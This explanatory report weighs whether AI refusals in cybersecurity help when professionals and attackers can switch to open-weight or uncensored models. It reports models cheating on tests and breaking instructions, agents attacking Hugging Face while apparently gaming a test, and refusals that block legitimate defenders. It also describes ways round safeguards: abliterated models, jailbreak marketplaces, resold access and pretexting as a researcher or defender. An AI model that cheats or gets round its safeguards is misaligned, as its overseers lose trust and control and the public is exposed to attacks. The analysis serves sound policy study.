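A professional who switches to the best open-weight model gives up a few months of AI progress, which may not matter for short tasks. They gain control over what the model may do and where their data goes, but have to handle the hardware, maintenance and checking that a hosted provider would handle for them. Most uncensored models are far smaller than the best open-weight ones, so switching to one usually means losing more capability.

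### How far behind are open-weight models?

On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best hosted models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores old and new models on one scale. Kimi scored 337, and the 93 days are counted from when the first publicly available proprietary model scored at least as much. That model was Claude Fable 5.1. Its successor, Fable 5.2, led the index with 368.

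Open-weight models fall a day further behind each day until a better one is released. They were 64 days behind when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November, and 93 days behind by the time Raschka wrote. A team that cannot use a Chinese model faces a longer lag, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best hosted models had six to seven months earlier. The score combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which Epoch AI says mostly measure how well a model builds exploits (working attacks on a software flaw). Incident responders who read logs or take malware apart rarely need to build exploits, so the lag in their work could be shorter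 or longer.

In tests closer to the malware analyst's job, the lag was about four months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, including some in reverse engineering, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months before it. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched a model released almost seven months before it, although AISI considers this weaker evidence because it ran fewer of these tests.

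A model's lag can also vary widely between kinds of work. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind overall at launch, but it scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American government study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at building exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

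Developers can widen this difference. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing it, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). A tester who has to prove a flaw is real might notice the loss, but a log analyst probably would not. The model is still strong at long attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched a Claude model from June on three new simulated networks, and that the cyber gap has broadly held since July.

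Open models may lag further behind closed ones on a team's own cases than on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can tune a model, intentionally or not, towards tests that anyone can read. A client's server logs are more like a private benchmark, because no model developer has seen them.

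### What does the lag mean for a working analyst?

A lag in months is easier to interpret as a difference in the length of task a model can handle. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes this conversion with data from METR, which estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months and finds that the limit for closed models doubles every 5.5 months:

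ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the best hosted model can complete 12-hour tasks half the time, an open-weight model with this lag can complete tasks of about 7 hours half the time. Mozilla concludes that either model is good enough for tasks under eight hours. That seems too generous, because by these figures the open-weight model would fail most eight-hour tasks. If cyber skills improve at the same pace, a lag of 6.5 months means the hosted model can handle tasks about 2.3 times as long as the open-weight model can, which lowers the open-weight limit to roughly 5 hours.

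An analyst may notice no difference when asking what one function does, but probably will when handing over a whole investigation. AISI saw something similar in a simulated 32-step attack, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

A weaker model that answers can be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. Suppose a hosted model solves 80 per cent of the malware tasks it accepts and an open-weight model solves 70 per cent of all such tasks. If the hosted model refuses 30 tasks out of 100, it solves 56 and the open-weight model solves 70. They would solve the same number if the hosted model refused 12.5 per cent of tasks (1 − 70/80). A team would do best by using both, because sending the 30 refused tasks to the open-weight model would bring the total to 77, provided those tasks are no harder than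 the rest.

When a refused request falls back from Fable to Opus 4.8, the analyst is choosing between an open-weight model and Opus 4.8, if it answers, so Fable's score may be the wrong comparison. In July the comparison still favoured Opus 4.8, which CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged more capable than GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, now matches Fable 5.1's overall score, so it may be stronger than Opus 4.8 for some refused work.

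### Which uncensored models are available?

Many security teams may not need an uncensored model. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the ordinary GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly on reverse engineering, which is a core part of malware analysis. A team could therefore test an ordinary model on its past cases before looking for an uncensored one.

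Professionals who do want an uncensored model have many to choose from. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. Producers published about 89 originals a month until a tool released in late 2025 automated the work, and about 338 a month afterwards.

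Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, describes the same growth, with Hugging Face listing more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. That exceeds 10a Labs' count of original models uncensored by any technique, probably because the listing includes repackaged copies.

Most of these models are much weaker than the leading open-weight ones. The most common size, at 41 per cent of the entries, was 3 to 8 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls "3T-class", would need about 3,000. The three-month lag applies to models of Kimi's size. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at up to a year for models that fit on a consumer graphics card. Altering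 a model to make it uncensored may reduce its accuracy further, as it did with the abliterated military models.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, and cybersecurity tools and document processing 16 per cent each. 10a Labs also classified the applications by purpose, labelling 411 (25 per cent) explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 ambiguous, meaning that they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

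These figures describe people who publish models and code, not those who use them, so they do not show how many users are professionals whose requests a hosted model refused. 10a Labs also reported no applications as legitimate, so a tool that a hospital's security team built for malware analysis would be classed as ambiguous at best.

The two best-documented switches by professionals, those of Hugging Face's responders and Andrew Ng's team, would not appear in these counts because both groups apparently used ordinary open-weight models. 10a Labs, by contrast, was looking for uncensored ones.

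### Why does removing one copy not remove the model?

Deleting the original model does not delete copies that others have made. These copies are in other people's accounts, in several file formats, and on separate services such as Ollama, which lets users install a model with one command. Hugging Face can delete files from its own site, but not from Ollama or from the computers of people who have downloaded them.

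Even a thorough search would often miss a copy. One prolific producer's 192 original models had about nine repackaged copies each. If moderators had a 90 per cent chance of finding and deleting each public upload, their chance of removing an original and all nine copies would be 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. This calculation leaves out private copies, which anyone who has them can upload again.

Action against the accounts that repackage models would affect more of the supply. Three of them produced 52 per cent of the repackaged copies, while 61 per cent of the people who made originals published only one. But one of the three, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, and 10a Labs says those models survive elsewhere as further copies. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the tools for altering models, told NPR he was working to keep the tool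 available if platforms take altered models down.

Because copies of an open-weight model persist, a model that a professional team relies on is unlikely to disappear, but a faulty or tampered copy can also stay in circulation after someone has found the problem.

### What does a team gain?

The main gain is that no outside company decides which requests are acceptable. NPR's report mentions cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks as legitimate uses for models without guardrails. Cisco Talos argues that a team should still have safeguards, but set its own. For example, a team could let its model take apart any malware but not connect to the internet.

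Running a model in-house keeps an analyst's questions private as well as the files. A request for help with a particular ransom note can reveal that a client has been attacked, even if the analyst uploads no files. This protection depends on who runs the model. A team that uses GLM through Z.ai's service avoids an American company's refusals but sends its data to a Chinese company.

Running a model in-house also keeps its behaviour stable, because nobody outside the organisation can update or withdraw it. A forensic investigator whose findings are challenged a year later can rerun the same model on the same evidence, which may be impossible with a hosted model that the developer has since replaced.

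However, a model that never changes falls further behind the leading models. Suppose each new open-weight model is three months behind when it appears, and a team takes a month to vet one and then uses it for a year. The team's lag starts at 4 months, reaches 16 just before the next replacement, and averages 10. Replacing the model every six months would reduce the average to 7 but double the vetting.

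### What does a team lose?

Hardware is the most obvious burden. GLM-5.2 is far too large for an office computer, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would need roughly four times as much memory. Talos says most security teams also lack the specialised skills to run such a system. Someone has to keep it working during a break-in, even overnight, whereas a hosted provider would have its own engineers on call.

Files from strangers are another risk, mainly with uncensored models. A team can download an ordinary open-weight model from its developer, but an uncensored one has been altered by someone else and often repackaged by a second person, since only 24 per cent of the producers 10a Labs identified also repackage models. Uploaded files can be dangerous, as when intruders got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. 10a Labs did not test the model files for hidden behaviour, so its survey does not show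 how many are unsafe. A cautious team would first run the model on an isolated machine, using old cases whose answers it knows.

The team also loses the provider's monitoring. According to NPR, developers cannot see what people ask a model that runs on the users' own computers. That protects clients' secrets, but it also means no outside company will notice if an employee misuses the model or a thief gains access to it. The team can keep its own records of requests, but those records are sensitive and must be protected too.

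Fewer refusals do not make a model more reliable. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 cheated and broke its instructions in tests by the security company Irregular. A model that ignored an instruction not to alter the evidence could ruin an investigation. Hosted models have similar faults. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to cheat on a test. A team therefore needs to check the work of both kinds of model.

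Uncensored models may also encourage users' mistakes. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to dangerous plans with cheerful encouragement. An analyst with no harmful intent could still propose wiping a server that holds evidence, and a model that objected would be more useful.

### How much does it cost?

For a small team, self-hosting a large open-weight model all month costs far more than paying for a hosted one. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at the developers' advertised prices in July 2026. Both prices are for hosted use, so the cost of self-hosting is an assumption.

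The table again assumes that a server costs $20 an hour, or $14,400 a month. It also assumes that each server can handle about 1,700 tasks a month, and adds $10,000 a month for an engineer's time. The small team has 100 tasks a month and needs one server, and the large team has 5,000 and needs three.

| Option | Small team, per month | Large team, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, hosted | $1,517 | $75,850 |
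| GLM-5.2, hosted by Z.ai | $612 | $30,600 |
| GLM-5.2 on the team's own servers | $24,400 | $53,200 |

Self-hosting costs the small team 16 times as much as Claude. It saves the large team $22,650 a month compared with Claude, but costs $22,600 a month more than using the same open-weight model through Z.ai's service. The extra $22,600 buys privacy and control, which a company handling clients' stolen data might be willing to pay for.

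The choice of model can matter more for cost than where it runs. In AISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, although DeepSeek's model did worse on long simulated attacks. Prices also change with each release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists GLM-5.3's launch price per million tokens (pieces of text) as $1.40 for new input, $0.26 for recently processed input that the service has stored, and $4.40 for output. An investigation that repeatedly submits the same log would therefore cost less than its total number of tokens suggests.

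A small team that needs privacy only in emergencies could rent a server when an incident begins. Three days at $20 an hour would cost $1,440, about as much as a month of Claude. The team would have to choose and test the model beforehand, and it might still find no server available.

These figures exclude the cost of refusals. If Claude refused 20 of the small team's 100 tasks, and an analyst spent three hours doing each by hand at $60 an hour, the extra work would cost $3,600, more than twice the team's whole Claude bill. Sending those 20 tasks to GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's service would cost about $122, if the team's clients allowed it.

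## Do refusals stop attackers, or do they switch as well?

Some attackers use models that won't refuse them. Criminals trade advice about uncensored models, and British officials report attacks that used cheap open models. Other attackers keep using hosted models, even when they have to steal or buy access, so those models probably offer something the alternatives lack. None of this evidence shows what share of attackers give up after a refusal.

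That share matters because a refusal prevents harm only if the malicious user does not get equal help elsewhere. Suppose a hosted model refuses 100 people, each of whom could have broken into a company with its help. If 90 of them get equally good help from an open-weight model, the refusals prevent at most ten break-ins, although the developer would record 100 successful refusals. If the 90 find only a weaker model and half of them fail with it, the refusals prevent up to 55 break-ins.

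### Criminal use of uncensored models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. Installing all 700,000 models on the site to test them, at ten minutes each, would have taken about 13 years, so the researchers traced how models were related instead. A model built from an uncensored one, using training data with the refusals removed, is probably uncensored too. The researchers first labelled 1,218 uncensored models, and a program then used these relationships to classify the rest of a network of 17,104 models.

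They then tested a random sample of 84 models from the results and confirmed that all were uncensored. If more than about 3.5 per cent of the 11,598 had been wrongly labelled, the sample would probably have included at least one of them.

However, Lin and colleagues call any model without proper safeguards uncensored, even if nobody altered it to refuse less. Their count therefore includes models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary starting point for developers building their own models. It had more than 19 million downloads, most of which probably had nothing to do with crime.

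The evidence of criminal use is much smaller in scale. The researchers found 52 web applications and 229 open-source ones that ran on uncensored models, and 32 listings about such models on three underground forums. Forum users mainly wanted the models for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced users gave newcomers instructions and scripts for building cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots, so a criminal does not need to know how to alter a model.

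The study shows that substitutes exist and that some criminals use them. It is weaker evidence that these people switched, because the listings don't show whether they had tried a hosted model first.

### Open models and resold access

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks on real organisations, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using programs that direct an AI model through the stages of an attack. Developers originally designed these programs for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences tested. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the wide availability of these programs, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

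Open-weight models and resold access get round different safeguards. An attacker who runs an open-weight model avoids the developer's classifiers and monitoring. A reseller provides access to a hosted model through someone else's account. The model's refusals probably remain, but if the developer notices the misuse and bans the account, the attacker can buy access to another. Resold access is therefore mainly a way round identity checks and bans. Some sellers also offer ways round refusals. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground marketplaces now offer jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services.

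The NCSC did not distinguish attackers who switched to an open model after a refusal from those who chose one because it was cheap. It also said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. Attackers gained speed, persistence and low cost. For many of them, a refusal with no substitute available would therefore have made the attack slower and more expensive, but would not necessarily have stopped it.

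### Why do attackers still use hosted models?

Developers still find many serious attackers to ban, which suggests that open-weight models don't meet every attacker's needs. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment. It found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

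Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes attackers who each used AI to sustain campaigns against multiple victims. They included a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several individuals seeking money, and a state espionage operator. According to the report, such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier (Anthropic, 2026).

These cases can support either side. A banned attacker loses an account and perhaps some work in progress, and someone who steals keys must spend time finding them. But the campaigns had reached several victims, so any refusals the attackers met did not stop them early enough.

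The banned accounts also can't be used to estimate how many attackers switch. Case studies are more likely to cover attackers who got help for weeks, because someone who asks one question, is refused and leaves rarely generates enough detail for one. An attacker who uses only open-weight models never appears in the data. Discussing Anthropic's data, the law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring.

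Attackers who stay with hosted models despite refusals may want the extra capability, since the best open-weight models still lag by several months in cybersecurity. Lawfare discusses an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in late January 2026. It was competitive with hosted models from two months earlier on structured cybersecurity tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. An attacker who needs a new way into a well-defended system therefore has more reason to put up with refusals than one who needs a script for sorting stolen files. Attackers may also stay because hosted models need no special hardware, and a stolen key may be cheaper than paying for access or buying that hardware.

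Restrictions seem to have slowed criminals for a time. Researchers told Axios in July 2026 that restricted access, high costs and a lack of incentive to change tactics had kept cybercriminals from adopting AI, and that these barriers were starting to fall. This is a judgement, not a measurement, and it does not separate the effect of restrictions from the effects of cost and lack of incentive.

The security expert Bruce Schneier expects the remaining benefit to be short-lived. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, he argues that open models will pass from person to person without guardrails, much as prewritten hacking tools did. He writes that having hosted models report malicious prompts to the authorities "could buy us a few months at best". His claim that smaller open models are already "just as good" as the leading hosted ones goes further than the tests support. A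 few months can still be valuable if software makers use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get equally capable models.

Switching also prevents the developer from monitoring the attacker. AISI notes that once a model's parameters are public, its developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards or restrict access. An attacker who moves to an open-weight model after a refusal may get worse help, but investigators lose the account records that could have led to a ban or a warning to victims.

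### Attackers who pose as defenders

An attacker can also stay with the same model and give a better reason for asking. In a 2026 pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, researchers sent requests for help with terrorism and varied only the stated purpose. The models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42 per cent when the user claimed to be doing research.

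The models refused 83 of every 100 requests that stated a harmful purpose. At least 25 of those 83, or about 30 per cent, would have succeeded on the same model with a more respectable explanation. The researchers allowed no follow-up questions or jailbreaks, so a persistent user might succeed more often.

This is compatible with the finding that cyber defenders met more refusals when they stated their authority, because the two results come from different comparisons. The defenders' requests were compared by whether they stated a role, while the 17 and 42 per cent figures come from comparing a claim of research with an open admission of bad intent. Claiming to be a researcher can lead to far fewer refusals than admitting bad intent, even if it leads to no fewer than giving no reason.

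Two of the 27 models had been stripped of their safety training, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Someone who found one of these would have little need to invent an innocent reason for asking. The test measured only how models respond, so it cannot show how many terrorists would look for such a model.

Real attackers use such stories. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators got Claude to help partly by claiming to work for a legitimate security company running defensive tests.

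Cases like this make developers wary of relaxing safeguards for anyone who says they are a defender. The tools in the NCSC's report make the problem harder, because an attacker using a program built for authorised testing may send a model much the same requests as a real tester. Identity checks can separate some attackers from testers, but stolen keys and resold accounts weaken these checks because the user may not be the person the developer approved.

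### Skilled attackers and novices

Refusals should hinder novices more than experts, because an expert can do a refused step by hand. Suppose an attack takes 20 requests and a model refuses each one, independently, 10 per cent of the time. A novice who needs all 20 answers succeeds 12 per cent of the time. An expert who can do any two refused steps by hand succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Real refusals tend to cluster on particular subjects, so the figures would differ, but the expert would still succeed more often.

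This difference remains when attackers switch models. If an open-weight model never refuses but gets one step in ten wrong, the novice again has a 12 per cent chance of getting 20 good answers. A weaker model's errors may therefore stop a beginner even when an expert can work around them.

On the other hand, skilled groups are better able to run a large model themselves and have more reason to avoid a developer's monitoring. But they gain the most from using the best models for difficult work, which may be why a state espionage operator appears in Anthropic's threat report even though such a group could presumably afford its own hardware.

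AI is also making the two groups harder to tell apart. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because individuals can now do work that once required a well-resourced team. Schneier worries most about people who gain the ability to do damage without the years of training that usually instil professional ethics. Refusals have the best chance of stopping these people, provided nobody gives them a ready-made alternative.

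### How much do novices gain from AI help?

A refusal can withhold only as much benefit as the answer would have given. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured this benefit directly on tasks that model the laboratory work of producing a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models, while everyone could use the internet. Participants worked on the tasks without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

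The trial found that AI gave no significant benefit on its main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The models ran without safety classifiers, so the result reflects the value of the help rather than how well safeguards would have withheld it. If such help made little difference to novices, refusing it would also have had little effect.

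But the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely with AI) to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main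 result.

The models' weaknesses in the trial may not last. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for some procedures but often recommended the wrong materials for others, and novices lacked the knowledge to notice. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology systems already make fewer such errors. Users may also get better at using the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

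Four new leading models also appeared while the trial was running, one of its authors writes in a commentary published by METR (2026). The author calls the result a "mid-2025 snapshot" and warns that trials like this may underestimate what a model can do once people have learned to use it and built tools around it. The author still considers the result very informative, because it surprised most experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

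Novices gained much more when the work stayed on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and design problems, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. Experts had also answered four of the sets of questions without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

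The contrast suggests that in mid-2025 practical skill was a bigger obstacle than information. A refusal can withhold information, but it has less effect on whether someone can keep cells alive. This obstacle is specific to physical work. An AI agent can carry out the steps of a cyberattack itself, so the biology trial is a poor guide to how much refusals hinder a novice hacker.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6 per cent of participants had little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, despite the models' safeguards. Participants could move freely between several companies' models, so if one refused, they could try another. Some had tested AI models before, which may have made them better than most novices at getting answers.

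Neither study covers skilled teams trying to develop something new. According to METR's commentary, trials with experts will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define. A skilled team could use an AI model's suggestions more effectively than the novices did, but might also have less need for the answers it refuses to give.

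## Does refusing a professional who can go elsewhere make anyone safer?

Refusing professionals' requests can make people safer overall, even when many professionals get help elsewhere, if the harm it prevents attackers from causing outweighs the help that everyone else loses. Professionals who find a good substitute lose less, so switching reduces the downside of refusing. Refusing becomes pointless only if attackers also find good substitutes, and a professional's success in finding one is weak evidence that attackers can.

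### A calculation for one refusal

A developer usually cannot tell which requests are malicious, so suppose it refuses every request of a certain kind. On average, each refusal has these two effects:

harm averted = m × H × (1 − s_m × q_m)

cost = (1 − m) × [B × (1 − s_l × q_l) + s_l × C]

Here m is the share of requests that are malicious. H is the extra harm a malicious user could do with the answer, compared with having no AI help, and B is the extra benefit to a legitimate user. Malicious and legitimate users switch to substitutes at rates s_m and s_l. The quality of those substitutes is q_m and q_l, where 1 means as good as the refused answer. C is the loss from each legitimate user's switch, including set-up time and lost monitoring. H, B and C can be in any unit, but it must be the same for all three.

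Suppose 1 per cent of requests are malicious, each could do 1,000 units of harm, and an answer is worth 5 units to a legitimate user. After a refusal, 80 per cent of malicious users find a substitute that is 90 per cent as good. Half of the legitimate users find one that is 80 per cent as good, and they lose 0.5 units each time they switch. All numbers in this section's calculations are illustrative.

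harm averted = 0.01 × 1,000 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.8

cost = 0.99 × [5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) + 0.5 × 0.5] ≈ 3.2

Refusing therefore does slightly more harm than good. The table shows what happens if fewer attackers find a substitute, or if each attacker could do ten times as much harm.

| Harm per malicious request | Attackers who find a substitute | Harm averted | Cost | Net value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
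| 1,000 | 80% | 2.8 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 6.4 | 3.2 | +3.2 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 28 | 3.2 | +24.8 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 64 | 3.2 | +60.8 |

In the first row, refusing would break even if 75 per cent of attackers found a substitute instead of 80, or if 1.15 per cent of requests were malicious instead of 1. Nobody has measured either figure that precisely, so a developer in this position could not know whether its refusals helped. In the last two rows, refusing would still be worthwhile even if the inputs were badly wrong.

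Researchers have begun to estimate some of these terms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models particular kinds of attack, such as ransomware against a small company, and estimates the risk with no significant use of AI and with every attacker making full use of it. The difference helps to estimate H, but it doesn't measure the effect of one company's refusals, because attackers could still use other models.

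### What does a professional's switch show?

Suppose the share of refused professionals who find a substitute rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and nothing else changes. The loss from a refusal falls from 3.2 to 1.8 units. The harm averted is still 2.8 units, so refusing is now worthwhile. Taken alone, a successful switch therefore strengthens the case for refusing, although critics often cite such switches as evidence that refusals are futile.

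Critics have a stronger argument if the same change also helps attackers, as a better open-weight model would, since both groups could use it. If it raised the professionals' substitution rate to 90 per cent and let every attacker find a substitute, the harm averted would fall to 1 unit, below the cost of 1.8. The conclusion could change even if both groups always switched at the same rate, because refusing would stop being worthwhile once about 91 per cent of each group found a substitute.

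Switching models may be easier or harder for professionals than for attackers. Hugging Face had the hardware, the staff and an urgent reason to switch, and few attackers have all three. But a bank's security team may need approval to use a new model, while a criminal can download it the same day. An attacker can also choose when to start, so a day spent setting up a model matters less to them than to a team with an intruder in its systems.

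A few exceptional attackers may matter more than the average one. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 malicious users could each do 100 units of harm and the remaining one could do 900,100. The average is still 1,000. With the other users as before, each refusal averts only 0.28 units of harm on average if that one user has a perfect substitute, and about 9.3 if that user has none. A survey of attackers would yield almost the same substitution rate in both cases.

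The developer therefore needs to know whether the most dangerous users can do without its model.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The first line of the formula gives the marginal risk of answering, because it leaves out the harm that attackers could do anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk:

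1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists already.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues designed the steps for decisions about publishing a model's parameters, but most also apply to refusals. The third and fifth steps affect H, since help with an attack that ordinary defences stop does little harm. The second and fourth affect the substitution terms. When they checked seven studies of misuse against their list, six did not cover every step.

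The results also varied with the kind of misuse. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) concluded that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. It found considerable added risk for sexual images of real people made without consent. A developer that refuses both kinds of request would need to assess the safety value of each refusal separately.

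The first of those judgements may be out of date. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open models, but by November 2026 British officials were reporting attacks with such models. More use of open models by attackers shows that the threat is real, which is a reason to take H seriously, but also that substitutes exist, which lowers the value of refusing.

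Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it can't weigh benefits against risks. The second line of the formula is an attempt to include the benefits. The formula still leaves out what they call "unknown unknowns", the risks that nobody has thought of.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world that has no modern AI from comparisons with the most risk-enabling models already available. If ten other models would give an attacker the same helpful answer, giving it still adds risk against the first baseline but almost none against the second. The formula uses the second kind of baseline, which is right for judging one refusal but can mislead when every company reasons the same way.

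Suppose five companies offer equally good models and all refuse a certain kind of request. Attackers can turn only to weaker tools, which restore 20 per cent of the lost help, so each refusal prevents 8 units of harm. The loss to professionals is at most 5 units, even if none of them finds a substitute. Then one company stops refusing. Ninety per cent of the attackers the others refuse get equally good help there, but only 70 per cent of the professionals do, because some have contracts that tie them to one supplier. A refusal by any of the other four companies now prevents 1 unit of harm and causes a loss of 1.8, so they stop refusing as well. Each decision is correct by the formula, but together they end a policy that had a net benefit of at least 3 units per request.

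Some companies' safety frameworks allow this kind of reasoning. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to their competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to stay more protective than the other developer.

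Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably compare their own models and safeguards with a rival's. A company may overestimate a rival's model or fail to notice some of its safeguards, and either mistake would make the company's own safeguards look less useful than they are. Attackers can also combine two models with different strengths to do more than either would allow alone, so a second model's answers can add risk even after the first has answered.

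Small increases in risk can also add up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if companies keep comparing themselves with a moving baseline, total risk may rise undetected. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that if a company includes rivals' expected models in its baseline, it could act recklessly because it assumes its rivals will.

The comparison with rivals is still valid, because a refusal that every attacker can avoid protects nobody, whatever the reason other companies stopped refusing. But when a company justifies answering by pointing to its rivals' models, its own model becomes another substitute that the next company will point to. The effect of one refusal therefore has to be calculated separately from the effect of an industry-wide policy.

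### What can crime displacement tell us?

Criminologists have for decades studied the similar question of whether crime moves elsewhere when a shop installs cameras or a city redesigns a dangerous tram stop. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures and found that displacement was the exception. When it did occur, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

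The evaluations looked for displacement in more than 570 places, times, targets or types of offence, and found it in 26 per cent. They found the opposite in 27 per cent, where crime fell outside the area or type of offence the measure targeted. One reason may be that offenders hear about a measure and overestimate its reach.

The 26 per cent is the share of examinations that found some sign of displacement, not the share of offenders who moved, so it should not be used as the substitution rate s_m in the formula. Two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was consistent with displacement, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, which recommends using the figures only as a general guide. Changing AI models is probably most like a change of tactics, where the offender pursues the same aim by another method. Researchers found this in 22 per cent of cases, but they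 looked for it only 49 times, compared with 272 times for movement to another place.

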